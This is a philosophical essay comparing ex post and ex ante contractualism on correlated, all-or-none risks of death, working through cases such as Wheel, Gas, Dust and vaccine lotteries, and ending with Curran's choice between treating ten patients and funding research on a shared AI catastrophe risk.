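No particular Californian is the worst off until the guns have fired. Francis thinks ex post contractualists fail to respect the separateness of persons in such cases. In his Fair Lottery, ninety-nine million people each have one ticket in a lottery with a hundred million tickets, and anyone whose ticket is drawn dies. You can either cancel the lottery or prevent ninety-nine million other people from each breaking a finger. There is a 99% chance that someone will die, so ex post contractualists who think a broken finger is irrelevant when compared with an almost certain death say you should cancel the lottery.

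Suppose Bill is the only entrant and has a single ticket. Francis thinks you may surely save the fingers, because we let people drive to hospital with a broken finger even though every car journey puts pedestrians at some tiny risk. So Bill's complaint, on its own, doesn't make the broken fingers irrelevant. His chance of dying is still one in a hundred million when the others enter, and Francis holds that the strength of his complaint can't depend on how many other people have the same one. The same is true of each of the ninety-nine million entrants. So although there is a 99% risk that one of them will die, Francis finds nobody who can complain of a 99% risk of death.

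Otsuka's answer, as Francis paraphrases it, is that the victim will be a real person, not a fiction or a crowd. Francis replies that if Bill has the complaint because his number will come up, then he should also have it when he enters alone, and an agent who doesn't know the winning number can't use such a theory. A defender of Otsuka might say instead that somebody definitely has the strong complaint, but it is not yet settled who. Francis thinks this also fails, because each entrant definitely lacks a strong complaint when alone, so by the same reasoning each definitely lacks one in the full lottery, which means that nobody has it.

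Ex post contractualists can refuse to consider the entrants only by name, because they hold that an agent must also consider people under outcome-dependent descriptions. But they must admit that much of the victim's complaint comes from facts about other people. Bill's own risk is the same throughout. The complaint rises to 99% because so many others hold tickets and no two of them can win. With ninety-nine million independent risks of the same size, the chance of at least one death would be about 63%.

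### Flying, building bridges and vaccinating children

Otsuka's discount does little to help ex post contractualists answer the objection that they would have to ban driving and other useful but slightly dangerous activities, because aviation or bridge building on a large scale is practically certain to kill someone. In Mass Vaccination, the chance that someone dies is so close to one that the worst-off child effectively has a full complaint, and the nine-hundredth worst-off child nearly does. According to Suikkanen, Scanlon tried to accommodate such activities by requiring only a reasonable level of precaution, but critics have questioned whether he can justify that standard within his theory.

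Suikkanen names Sune Holm and Otsuka as defenders of the ex post view against Frick. Holm accepts that ex post contractualists need a way to avoid banning aviation, but suspects they won't share Frick's feeling that a vaccine is acceptable when it prevents only a non-fatal disease and is sure to kill someone. Holm also questions Frick's argument from Clara, the child who takes Vaccine 2 on her own. Frick assumes that giving it to her is right even if she dies. Holm suggests separating the decision from the action. An action may be wrong because it kills someone, while the probability of a death bears on whether we should decide to do it. Clara could then have a full complaint if she dies, just like a child in the mass programme, and the difference would be that we could predict a death in the mass programme.

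Frick asked why an unlucky child should have a stronger complaint just because someone else would have died in her place. Holm points out that in Vaccine 2, one child's survival would not have caused another's death, because the failures are independent. Frick's question fits Wheel better, because there the ball has to hit somebody.

Suikkanen wants ex post contractualists to be able to choose Vaccine 2. His "risk-acknowledging" version keeps the victim's complaint at full strength but lets people complain about risks as well as harms. In an example he borrows from James Lenman, Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith. If the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain that Jones put him in danger. If it does, he can also complain that Jones shot him. Even Scanlon allows a single person's complaints to be added together.

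A child whose leg Vaccine 1 paralyses can therefore object both to the paralysis and to having lived under a rule that exposed her to it. A child who dies from Vaccine 2 can object to his death and to the risk he ran. His death is much worse than her paralysis, but his risk was much less serious than hers, because it was only one in a thousand. If complaints about risk are weighty enough, the paralysed child has the stronger complaint overall, and the doctors should use Vaccine 2.

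The risks would have to carry quite a lot of weight. On Rüger's scale, the child who dies loses 8 and the paralysed child loses 2. If we measure the seriousness of a risk by expected loss, the risk from Vaccine 1 is 2, since paralysis is certain, and the risk from Vaccine 2 is 0.008. To make up the gap of 6 between the harms, each unit of expected loss would have to count for just over three units of actual harm. Suikkanen leaves the weight open, so that different versions of his view can match whatever the right verdicts turn out to be. This protects the view from counterexamples, but we then need some other way to find out what the right verdicts are.

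In Shared Batch, the complaint about risk would be just as strong. The complaint about death is harder to apply, because most likely no child will die, and ex post contractualists would have to discount even the worst-off child's complaint to a thousandth of its full strength.

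## Why a risk that kills everyone or no one divides ex post contractualism

Gas makes Steuwer's ranking easy to fill in. The worst-off Californian dies only if the gas turns toxic, and so does everyone else down to the last place, so the formula gives the same result for every *k* from 1 to 40,000,000:

complaint of the *k*-th worst off = *h* × P(*N* ≥ *k*) = *h* / 40,000,000

These complaints still add up to *h*, a full complaint against death, but no place in the ranking has more than a forty-millionth of it. For someone with fifty years left to live, a one-in-40-million chance of dying shortens life by about forty seconds on average. If losing a leg is again a fifth as bad as dying, Bob Johnson's complaint is eight million times as strong as the strongest complaint against the gas. So ex post contractualists who would sacrifice his leg to avoid spinning the wheel seem to have to spare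 his leg here and release the gas.

### Where the two views meet

Ex ante contractualists get the same numbers. Each Californian's own risk of death is one in 40 million, so each also has a complaint of *h*/40,000,000 under her own name. "Ann dies" and "someone dies" are the same event in Gas, whereas in Wheel the first is extremely unlikely and the second is certain. The two kinds of contractualist disagree about which descriptions of people to use, but in Gas every description comes with the same chance of death.

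Only an all-or-none risk has this effect. Suppose everyone has the same risk of death, *p*. Whenever one of them, Ann, dies, someone dies, so the chance that someone dies can't be lower than *p*. It can equal *p* only if nobody ever dies without Ann. The same is true of everyone else, so the chance equals *p* only if they all die together or not at all. So of all the ways to spread a given individual risk over a population, the all-or-none way gives the worst-off person the weakest complaint.

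This does solve one problem for ex post contractualists. In a case Steuwer calls Water, every Californian will lose a little finger to a pollutant unless the authorities neutralise it with a chemical. The chemical gives each person an independent one-in-40-million chance of dying. If the state decides, the chance that someone dies is 63%, which may be enough to rule out the chemical. If Santa Barbara County decides for its 450,000 residents, the chance is just over 1%, which may not be enough. Every local authority could then be right to release the chemical although the state would be wrong to do so. Steuwer finds it absurd that putting together people who have no complaint should produce someone who has one. If a single chance event determined whether everyone in California died, the strongest complaint would be *h*/40,000,000 whether the state or the county decided.

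### Three commitments that conflict

Steuwer uses Gas to argue that ex post contractualists cannot keep everything they would like to keep:

1. **Ex Post Discounting.** An agent should discount complaints by place in the ranking, as above.
2. **Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss.** Options that differ only in how the same expected losses are spread are equally hard to justify, as Steuwer concluded about Wheel and Guns.
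3. **No adding up of trivial complaints.** However many trivial complaints there are, they do not outweigh one person's serious complaint.

In Wheel, the victim's full complaint against death outweighs Bob's complaint, so the government must not spin the wheel. Wheel and Gas both have one expected death, so treating them equally means that the government must not release the gas either. But after discounting, the complaint at each place in the ranking is only a forty-millionth of a full complaint against death, and none of these outweighs the loss of a leg. Only their sum could outweigh it, and the ban on adding up trivial complaints rules that out.

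The argument holds without Bob. If the government had to choose between the wheel and the gas, the two would tie under equal treatment. But if it compared the strongest complaints, it would release the gas, preferring a tiny chance of killing everybody to the certainty of killing one person.

### Multiplying a complaint by the people who share it

Scanlon has suggested that numbers might matter indirectly. Only individual complaints count, but it may be unreasonable to insist on one's complaint when a great many people have complaints on the other side. Steuwer turns this into a formula in which an agent multiplies the complaint attached to each place in the ranking by the number of people equally affected. In Gas, that gives 40,000,000 × *h*/40,000,000, or *h*. Bob then loses his leg, as he does in Wheel.

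But in the transmitter room case, a great many football fans also have complaints against helping Jones immediately. If an agent may multiply one Californian's complaint by forty million, it is hard to see why she may not multiply one fan's complaint by the size of the audience, and then Jones has to wait until the match ends. Steuwer calls this bringing aggregation in "through the back door". The formula may not even give equal treatment in Guns, where no two places in the ranking have the same chance of death. If "equally affected" means having an equal chance of harm, no one else is equally affected, so the strongest complaint is not multiplied and stays at 0.63*h*.

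### Is a small chance of death ever trivial?

One could deny the assumption, made so far, that a one-in-40-million chance of death is trivial beside a lost leg. Unlike the football fans, who complain of annoyance, the Californians complain of death, however unlikely. Perhaps a complaint against death remains relevant to a serious injury at any probability. If so, the government may add up the complaints in Gas and still refuse to add up those of the fans.

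Francis defends a view of this kind with a similar case. There is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will be killed, and a hundred Texans face certain death. You can remove the danger to New York or save the Texans, but not both. Protecting New York saves 800 lives on average. According to Francis, the most common ex ante and ex post views both imply that you should save the Texans, because on those views each New Yorker's claim is too weak to be relevant. Francis thinks you should protect New York, because the New Yorkers will die if the danger turns out to be real, and that makes their claims relevant to the Texans' claims. On this view, the small probability affects only how much each claim adds to the total.

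Steuwer has three objections to treating small risks of death as special. One is that ex ante contractualists could do it too. In Wheel, they could add up 40 million chances of one in 40 million and arrive at a full complaint against death without mentioning "the worst-off Californian". Yet protecting the Californians in Wheel was a large part of the reason for being an ex post contractualist. The name of Francis's view, "Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance", rather supports this objection. The objection is a problem for people who want to defend the ex post view, but not for those who only want the right answer in Gas.

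Another objection is that the proposal does not deliver equal treatment. Suppose that missing fifteen minutes of a match is as bad for one viewer as a one-in-40-million chance of death is for one Californian. Making a million viewers miss the football to spare one person that risk would be odd, so the viewers' complaints must be able to add up against it. But then fifty million viewers would outweigh the forty million Californians in Gas, where the expected loss is one life, while no number of viewers would outweigh one identified person who was certain to die. The government would therefore give a statistical life less protection than an identified one, which is what equal treatment was supposed to prevent. A defender could insist that missing a match never counts against even a tiny risk of death, but then it would be hard to justify letting anyone drive to the match, since driving also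 carries a small risk of death.

Steuwer's remaining objection adapts an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm. You can either save one person's life or save another's and also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat shouldn't decide who lives. Steuwer replaces the sore throat with a tiny risk of death. You can save only one of two people from death, and saving one of them involves calling an ambulance, which has a very small chance of killing someone on the way. If even the smallest risk of death is relevant, it breaks the tie, and it would be wrong to save the person who needs the ambulance. Steuwer finds this implausible and concludes that equally strong complaints should be either all relevant or all irrelevant, whether they concern a minor harm or a small risk of a terrible one. The example will do little to persuade anyone who thinks a sore throat may break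 a tie.

### Complaints within each possible outcome

Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, considers another approach that does not use the ranking. It starts from the idea that the complaint of "the person who is worst off" does not reflect how bad the worst case would be for everyone else in it. An agent could instead consider each way the world might turn out, ask what complaints people would have if it turned out that way, and then adjust for the probability of that outcome.

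This works well in Gas. If the gas will turn toxic, forty million people each have a full complaint against death. These complaints are relevant to a lost leg, so they add up to 40,000,000*h*, and discounting the total by the probability leaves *h*. The same method gives *h* in Wheel. The government therefore treats the two cases alike, without adding up any complaint that is trivial in the outcome where it arises.

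Ex post contractualists face a problem when people have complaints in different outcomes and the agent has to decide which complaints are relevant to which. Steuwer imagines a miner, Anne, who is trapped and will die unless you rescue her. The same money could cure a very large number of sore throats. There is a small chance that she is already dead. The sore throats are irrelevant if she is alive, but if she is dead, nothing competes with them, so they become relevant and the agent may add them up. Suppose the chance that she is dead is 1% and a sore throat is a millionth as bad as death. Anne's complaint is then 0.99*h*, and each sore throat contributes a hundred-millionth of *h*, so slightly more than 99 million sore throats outweigh her life. Since any real rescue might come too late, a contractualist who judges relevance separately in each outcome could hardly ever say that sore throats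 don't add up against a life.

She could require complaints to be relevant to the strongest competing complaint in any possible outcome. But suppose Anne is almost certainly dead, and the money could relieve many people's moderate chronic pain, which we can assume is irrelevant to a certain death. Even a tiny chance that Anne is alive would then oblige you to attempt the rescue. Discounting the complaints before comparing them avoids this, but in Gas it reduces each Californian's complaint to *h*/40,000,000 again, which caused the original problem.

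Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* combines ex ante and ex post perspectives. Steuwer thinks this hybrid has the same problem, because its ex post part determines relevance within each outcome.

### Letting shared deaths count for less

Steuwer, who defends a form of the ex ante view, thinks ex post contractualists should give up equal treatment and allow the government to release the gas. They would then have to accept that once one person is at risk, putting others at risk along with her makes hardly any difference. If another gas had the same one-in-40-million chance of turning toxic but could kill only one Californian, the strongest complaint against it would also be *h*/40,000,000. Bob's complaint would therefore outweigh the strongest opposing complaint in both cases or in neither, although expected deaths are forty million times higher in Gas.

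Ex post contractualists would also lose some of their case against the ex ante view, whose defenders they often accuse of neglecting statistical victims, people who will die but whom nobody can yet name. In Gas, they would accept one expected death to save Bob's leg, though they would sacrifice the leg to save an identified Californian from certain death. Steuwer concludes that the two views differ only in how far they are biased against statistical lives. The ex post view's bias depends on correlation, since its defenders protect the statistical victim in Wheel but not the victims in Gas.

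Some contractualists are willing to give up equal treatment. Curran, who applies the same discount to a shared AI risk, argues that an expected number of deaths matters only insofar as it indicates what we can actually expect to happen. In Gas, the expected number is one, but we can actually expect nobody to die. This is a fair reason to distinguish Gas from Wheel. It is less helpful for the gas that could kill only one person, because there too we can expect nobody to die.

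In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argues that ex post contractualists should never have accepted the principle. In the paper's example, you must either fire a revolver once at a person, with one round in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Both choices have the same expected deaths, but Zameska thinks you must destroy the box, because contractualists owe justification to actual people. If the box is occupied, the two people have equally strong complaints and you could justify either choice. If it is empty and you fire the revolver, you have put a real person at risk to protect nobody. Destroying the box is therefore the only choice you could justify whether or not someone is inside.

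The same reasoning seems to require destroying the box when it has a one-in-six chance of containing a hundred people. The expected number of deaths is then almost seventeen instead of one-sixth. Zameska attributes this to contractualists' general refusal to aggregate and concedes that it may count against contractualism itself.

However, Zameska's argument gives no reason to treat Gas more leniently than Wheel. Zameska tentatively suggests discounting a complaint by the chance that there is anyone to make it, but everyone at risk in both cases certainly exists. Each Californian would therefore keep a full complaint against the gas. But every pedestrian whom a careful driver might hit would also keep a full complaint, and contractualists would again have trouble permitting people to drive.

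### When only some people die

Most disasters would kill some people and spare others. Suppose an event has probability *q* and would kill a share *f* of a population of *n* people, who are all equally likely to die. Each person's individual risk is *q* × *f*, and the expected number of deaths is *q* × *f* × *n*. In the ranking, the complaint at each of the first *f* × *n* places is *q* × *h*, because whoever occupies them dies if the event happens. There are no complaints at the places below. The strongest complaint therefore doesn't depend on *f*, provided that the event would kill at least one person. On the ex ante view, each person's complaint is *q* × *f* × *h*, which equals the strongest ex post complaint only when *f* is 100%.

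The table applies this to forty million people who each have a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Expected deaths are 40,000 in every row, and the complaints are fractions of *h*.

| Share killed (*f*) | Probability of the event (*q*) | Deaths if it happens | Strongest complaint, ex post | Each person's complaint, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 40,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 1% | 4,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
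| 1% | 10% | 400,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 80,000 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 40,000 | 1 | 0.001 |

If Bob's leg is worth 0.2 on this scale, an ex post contractualist who compares complaints one at a time will sacrifice it to prevent a 50% chance of 80,000 deaths, but not to prevent a 0.1% chance of 40 million deaths.

The complaint in the top row is weak because the event is improbable. If an event that would kill everyone had a 30% probability, each person would have a complaint of 0.3*h*, which outweighs Bob's leg without adding complaints together. Each complaint is presumably also strong enough to be relevant to a certain death. Contractualists who accept partial aggregation could then add up the forty million complaints and treat the danger as equivalent to twelve million certain deaths. For them, Steuwer's three commitments conflict only when *q* is low enough to make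 the complaints irrelevant.

With an all-or-none risk, though, everyone's complaint becomes irrelevant at the same point. Suppose a complaint counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as a competing complaint against certain death. An all-or-none risk of 10% to forty million people then counts as much as four million certain deaths, while a risk of 9.9% counts for nothing. If the risks were independent, the same change would reduce the total only from about 4,000,000 to about 3,960,000, because nearly all the complaints in the ranking with any strength would still be close to full strength.

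## Identified and statistical victims when everyone is at risk

If the government releases the gas in Gas, it won't know whether anybody will die, but it could already name the possible victims, since they are everyone in California. In Wheel, it knows that somebody will die but not who. These are different kinds of ignorance, and most of the philosophical writing about unnamed victims concerns the second.

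In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, the philosopher Norman Daniels gives the example of Jessica McClure, an identified victim who fell into a Texas well in 1987. People sent her family $700,000. Statistical victims include the children who will fall into wells next year if nobody caps the wells better. Daniels first thought that our greater readiness to help identified victims could have no moral force, but he changed his mind after considering arguments on both sides. In *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015) link this readiness to a habit of putting treatment before prevention.

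People who face a universal catastrophe don't fit well as either identified or statistical victims. Each of them has a name and an address, like Jessica, but nobody knows that they are in trouble. With statistical children, we can be fairly sure that some child will fall into a well, but we don't know which one.

### One Californian with the wrong gene

Otsuka's sequence of cases begins with **Dust**, which Steuwer restates. The choice is the same as in Wheel, except that the hazard would reach California as a cloud of dust. The dust kills only people with a certain genetic predisposition, and exactly one Californian has it. The government knows this but can't find out who that person is.

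For Frick, it matters whether the government can identify the carrier. If it can't, or if doing so would cost too much, each Californian has a complaint only against a one-in-40-million risk of death, and Bob keeps his leg. If a blood test identified the carrier, she would have a full complaint against death, and Bob would lose his leg. The test would make the strongest Californian complaint forty million times stronger without changing what the dust does to anyone. Suikkanen mentions this as a general problem for ex ante views, saying that they give moral significance to irrelevant information about who people are.

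Otsuka and Steuwer think the carrier has a full complaint whether or not the test is done, because her death is no less certain when the government doesn't know who she is. Steuwer still counts this as an ex ante complaint, since "the Californian with the predisposition" is a fixed description, like "the person in the last box" in Rüger's hostage case.

Rüger has another argument against giving weight to whether victims are identified. Suppose each of two vaccines would fail for a different group of a thousand children, and the doctors don't know who is in either group. They pick one vaccine at random, and before using it they learn which children it will fail. If identification mattered, they would now have a reason to switch to the other vaccine, whose victims are still anonymous. Rüger thinks switching would be an unnecessary second lottery that arbitrarily favors one group of children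 over the other.

Frick can answer that the government owes people a justification based on what it could reasonably find out. Steuwer replies that contractualism requires an act to be justifiable, whether or not anyone actually delivers the justification. He imagines a president apologising to Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, born on 1 June 1975, whom the dust will kill. In another version, the president apologises to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever he or she may be". Steuwer thinks the second apology is just as good, because it is still meant for one person and her birthday and address have no bearing on whether she should die.

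But Steuwer disagrees with Otsuka about Wheel. Before the wheel spins, an apology to "the Californian who is going to die" is addressed to no one in particular. If the government takes Bob's leg to avoid spinning the wheel, nobody can tell him for whose sake he lost it, because the wheel will never have picked anyone.

### The same patient under two names

A person can have more than one fixed description, and her prospects may look different under each. Mahtani (2017) argued in *The ex ante pareto principle* that this makes it unclear when an option is better for everyone in prospect. According to Steuwer, Mahtani credits Hare with inspiring a case about two patients.

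Mahtani's later paper, *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, gives a version with numbers. Penelope, a doctor, is expecting two patients, Alice and Belinda, and has one dose of a medicine that both need. The receptionist tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones is running late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients but thinks each is equally likely to be Ms Smith. A full dose is worth 10 to a patient, half a dose 4, and no dose 0.

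If Penelope gives the full dose to whoever arrived first, Alice and Belinda each have an even chance of getting 10, which is worth 5 and is better for both of them than half a dose. But Ms Smith will certainly get 10 and Ms Jones will certainly get 0, so Ms Jones would do better if Penelope split the dose. Alice and Belinda are the same two people as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, so a third person's interests could not explain the difference.

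Steuwer discusses a similar case, in which a doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases. He thinks the doctor should consider them as "the patient with disease x" and "the patient with disease y", not by name. She knows that any treatment will help one patient to the detriment of the other, and she would lose sight of this if she thought of them by name.

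Mahtani objects to choosing people's descriptions by their most relevant characteristics, because deciding what is relevant is already a moral choice. Descriptions are also easy to invent. If a coin has rolled under the sofa, we can define "the F" as Chris if it landed heads and Dom if tails. Mahtani also doesn't think it helps to require descriptions that pick out the same person in every possibility. Penelope doesn't know whether Alice is Ms Smith, so at least one of those names must refer to different people in different possibilities she considers.

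Steuwer could answer that his fixed descriptions only have to stay fixed across the possible *outcomes of the action*. Nothing Penelope does with the medicine will change who arrived first, so both sets of names qualify. She should then use the set that reveals the patients' real chances, Ms Smith and Ms Jones. This rule won't persuade someone like Frick, who thinks chance and ignorance should count alike.

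Mahtani's preferred solution is to call an option better for everyone only if it is better for everyone under every suitable set of descriptions. If one set were enough, nearly any option with the higher total would qualify, and the principle would be practically the same as utilitarianism. Suppose an option gives six people 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. We can use the unseen roll of a die to define six new descriptions, each equally likely to refer to any of the six people. Under these descriptions everyone has prospects worth 2, even though the distribution is unequal. An option with a higher total would therefore be better for everyone under descriptions like these.

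### When a new description changes nothing

A third option, not in Mahtani's paper, is for Penelope to give both patients an untested drug that will either cure them both completely or do nothing for either, with a 50% chance of each.

| Prospects of | Full dose to first arrival | Split dose | Untested drug for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Belinda | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ms Smith | 10 | 4 | 5 |
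| Ms Jones | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The drug is worth 5 to each patient under either name, because whoever Ms Smith is, she recovers if and only if the drug works. It is therefore better than splitting the dose, even on Mahtani's strict test. For the same reason, the chance of death in Gas was the same under every description, as it is for any all-or-none risk.

In less extreme cases, the share of people who would die limits how much a new description can matter. Suppose again that a disaster with probability *q* would kill a share *f* of the population, so that everyone's own risk is *q* × *f*. No description can pick out someone whose risk is higher than *q*, because nobody dies unless the disaster happens. A new description can therefore make a complaint at most 1/*f* times as strong as before. This limit is forty million times in Dust and about 1.1 times if a disaster would kill nine people in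 ten. If it would kill everyone, the complaint stays the same.

Describing someone differently can still change their expected loss. If Chris is twenty and Dom is eighty, "the F" is equally likely to be either, so the F's expected loss of life lies between theirs. But all three have the same chance of dying.

If ex ante contractualists neglect the victims of an all-or-none risk, it can't be merely because nobody can name them. Suppose scientists became certain that the gas would turn toxic. Every Californian would then have a full complaint against death, even on Frick's view. In Dust, someone is already certain to die, but Frick still discounts each complaint to a forty-millionth. In Gas, he discounts complaints only because the disaster is improbable. If Bob asks for whose sake he would lose his leg, the government can answer that he would lose it for everyone in California.

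According to the abstract of *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis*, how far lives are "statistical" or "identified" depends on information about how risks differ between individuals. When everyone faces the same all-or-none risk, there are no such differences to learn about.

### Chance, ignorance and a disaster already on its way

Steuwer calls his position *objective ex ante contractualism* because it discounts complaints by objective chance, a probability that is a feature of the world and not of someone's beliefs about it. On this view, Bob should lose his leg in Dust, where the carrier's chance of dying from the dust is 100%, but keep it in Wheel, where each Californian's chance of dying from the wheel is one in forty million. Frick would spare Bob's leg in both cases, and Otsuka would sacrifice it in both.

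Steuwer defends the difference by distinguishing *doomed* victims from *luckless* ones. The victim of the wheel is luckless, because she had an excellent chance of surviving and someone else could easily have died instead. The carrier was doomed as soon as the government released the dust. Steuwer borrows the philosopher John Broome's idea that people who lose out have a stronger complaint if they could never have won.

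Steuwer accepts that a vaccine's biology can therefore matter morally. Carriers of a fatal gene have full complaints, but if a random mutation kills just as many people, each person has only a tiny complaint. By contrast, John (2014) claims in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* that ex ante contractualism fits our intuitions in many public health cases however we interpret the probabilities.

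Steuwer argues that there can be luckless victims even if physics is deterministic and everything was always going to happen as it did, because chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. Perhaps a coin lands heads if someone flips it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons and tails if the force is very slightly greater. But nobody can flip a coin that precisely. A person can only choose to flip it, and at that level the result is a matter of chance. Once the coin has landed under her hand, the result is no longer a matter of chance, even though she doesn't yet know what it is.

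An AI catastrophe could resemble the coin at either stage. It might depend on decisions that people have yet to make, much as Steuwer thinks the next presidential election is open at the level of human action. Or developers might already have built a system that will kill everyone but that nobody can tell apart from a safe one. In Steuwer's cases of doomed victims, other people always survive, so applying his view to the second possibility requires an inference.

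He can't get from ignorance to certainty here by choosing a better description of the victim, as he does in Dust. If the system is dangerous, everyone will be killed, and if it is safe, nobody will be. So each person's objective chance of being killed is either one or zero, and describing her differently won't reveal which.

Steuwer could say that everyone has a full complaint because everyone *might* be doomed. But then the slightest suspicion that a disaster was already on its way would outweigh Bob's leg. Alternatively, he could say that the strength of people's complaints depends on the facts, whether or not anyone can discover them. His reply to Frick gives this some support, because it suggests that justifiability should be judged as if we knew all the facts. But the government would then have no idea what it may do, and Steuwer insists elsewhere that contractualism must guide choices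 on the available evidence.

On the most natural reading, the government should weight the two possible complaints by their probabilities. If there is a 1% probability that everyone is doomed, each person has a complaint of 0.01*h*, where *h* is again a full complaint against death. A 1% objective chance that everyone will die gives the same result. So the strength of complaints against an all-or-none risk depends on how probable the disaster is, not on whether that probability reflects chance or ignorance, although this distinction makes a large difference between Wheel and Dust.

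### A patient who is dying now

Suppose a patient will certainly die without an expensive treatment, and the same money could instead remove a danger shared by all ten million people in her country. Both she and the others are easy to identify, so if she has a special claim to help, it must be because she is certain to die without it, while each of them might survive.

This makes some defenses of helping identified victims harder to apply. Stefánsson's *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances* discusses Michael Slote's view that we may give priority to identified people because empathy responds more to what is present and definite. Stefánsson objects that some people may attract no empathy, although their lives matter just as much. It is also unclear what the view implies about a shared danger, where the harm is not definite but the people at risk are, and include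 everyone the decision-maker loves.

Defenses that depend on how concentrated the risk is still apply. The patient's risk is 100%, while everyone else's is small. Frick's contractualism gives her priority, as it does the trapped miner, unless some other principle overrides this. Daniels gives concentration much less weight, and Stefánsson quotes him as writing that it "may matter morally in breaking ties but not do more". On his view, if the shared danger has a one-in-ten-million probability, removing it saves one life on average, so the tie is broken in the patient's favor. If the probability is even slightly higher, the money should go to the ten million.

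Stefánsson suggests a position between these two, on which extra chances of survival usually have *decreasing marginal moral value*, so raising someone's chance from 0% to 10% does more good than raising it from 80% to 90%. He argues that this respects everyone equally, since the same increase from the same starting point is worth the same whoever gets it.

For illustration, let the value of a survival chance be its square root. Saving the patient takes her from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. Removing a tiny risk *q* from another person takes her from √(1 − *q*) to 1, a gain of about *q*/2. The ten million then have priority only if removing their shared danger saves more than two lives on average, that is, if the danger's probability exceeds one in five million.

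The patient's advantage shrinks when everyone else is also in serious danger. If other people had about a 50% chance of surviving the period, the threshold on the same scale would fall from two expected lives to about 1.4. Stefánsson thinks this is right, because a poor country where many people die young has less reason to spend heavily on patients who are close to death. He also suggests that the value of an extra chance of survival may start to increase when someone is very close to certain survival, which could strengthen the case for removing a small shared danger.

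On this view, only each person's own chance counts, so it makes no difference whether the ten million would die together or separately. But it may matter whether the outcome is already determined, because Stefánsson, like Steuwer, has objective chances in mind. Suppose facts that nobody knows have already determined whether the shared disaster will happen. If it will, all ten million now have no more chance of surviving than the patient does, and saving each of them is worth as much as saving her. Weighted by probability, the gain is *q* per person instead of *q*/2, so the ten million would have priority as soon as more than one expected life was at stake. This goes beyond Stefánsson's own examples but seems to follow from them, and the same would be true if the ten million faced separate diseases already determined by their genes.

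## Ten patients or an AI risk shared by a hundred million people

Curran discusses a choice much like the one between a dying patient and a danger shared by the patient's whole country, except that the danger comes from AI. In her case, Catastrophic Risk, a philanthropist called Arthur can afford either to treat ten patients or to fund AI security research. The patients have no other options left, and they will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly survive with it. Meanwhile, a country of a hundred million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe within their lifetimes, and Arthur's donation to the research would halve that risk.

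The research would save fifty lives on average and the treatment only ten. Curran argues that Arthur must pay for the treatment anyway, and that contractualists of every kind should agree. Her main target is longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority. She uses the case as a model of attempts to help people who don't exist yet, but the hundred million people in the case are alive now, so the argument applies to them directly.

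### Four verdicts

Let *h* again be the strength of a complaint against certain death. On the ex ante view, each patient's complaint against the research is almost *h*. Each inhabitant's complaint against the treatment is 0.0000005*h*, because the research would reduce her risk of death by 0.0000005. A patient's complaint is about two million times as strong as an inhabitant's, so if Arthur compares complaints one at a time, he must treat the patients.

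If he accepts partial aggregation, he may be able to add up the inhabitants' complaints. These total 50*h*, so they outweigh the patients' 10*h* if they are relevant. Curran thinks they are not, for the same reasons that make people suspicious of aggregation in general. Nobody will suffer the sum of a hundred million small changes in prospects, just as no football fan suffers the whole audience's annoyance. It also seems disrespectful to weigh other people's minuscule risks against the life of someone who is about to die.

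The ex post view gives the same numbers, since this is an all-or-none risk. The research lowers the chance of death by five in ten million at every place in Steuwer's ranking, from the worst-off inhabitant to the hundred-millionth. An ex post contractualist who rejects aggregation therefore chooses the treatment too. Curran has a further argument for ex post contractualists who accept partial aggregation. Arthur can be 99.99995% sure that no inhabitant will die because he helped the patients, so he can't tell the patients that he let them die because he expected to save others.

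*Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* (Curran 2022) has a smaller case that makes the effect of correlation easier to see. Bernard has a deadly disease and needs all five doses of a medicine. The same doses could vaccinate five other people, exactly one of whom will otherwise fall ill. On the ex ante view, Bernard's complaint is five times as strong as anyone else's. On the ex post view, the strongest complaints on each side tie, because one of the five is certain to die if Bernard gets the medicine. If instead there is a one-in-five chance that all five fall ill, and otherwise none does, each person's risk is still one in five and the expected number of deaths is still one. But the strongest ex post complaint against treating Bernard falls from *h* to *h*/5.

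In a discussion below an online *Summary* of the 2022 paper, the philosopher Richard Chappell asks why a risk that never comes true should give anyone a discounted ex post complaint, when in the end either a hundred million people die or nobody does. The reply is that people have to decide before they know the outcome, which is also Steuwer's point. It adds that without discounting, a one-in-100-billion chance of killing a bystander would be enough to forbid curing somebody's terrible migraine.

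### If the deaths were independent

Curran contrasts this with a variant in which each inhabitant has an independent risk of dying because of AI. About a hundred people would then die without the research and about fifty with it. She thinks ex post contractualists could favor the research here, because Arthur could tell the patients that he expected to save fifty other people. For simplicity she speaks of fifty complaints against death, but notes that there are really a hundred million, each with a slightly different discount.

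Steuwer's ranking can fill in the details. Since some people die either way, each complaint depends on how much the research lowers the chance of death at that place. If *N* is the number of deaths:

complaint of the *k*-th worst off = *h* × [P(*N* ≥ *k* without research) − P(*N* ≥ *k* with research)]

| Place in the ranking | Chance of death without research | Chance of death with research | Complaint (fraction of *h*) |
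|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |
| 50th | Almost 100% | 52% | 0.48 |
| 60th | Almost 100% | 9% | 0.91 |
| 75th | 99.6% | 0.06% | 0.995 |
| 90th | 85% | Almost 0 | 0.85 |
| 100th | 51% | Almost 0 | 0.51 |
| 125th | 1% | Almost 0 | 0.01 |

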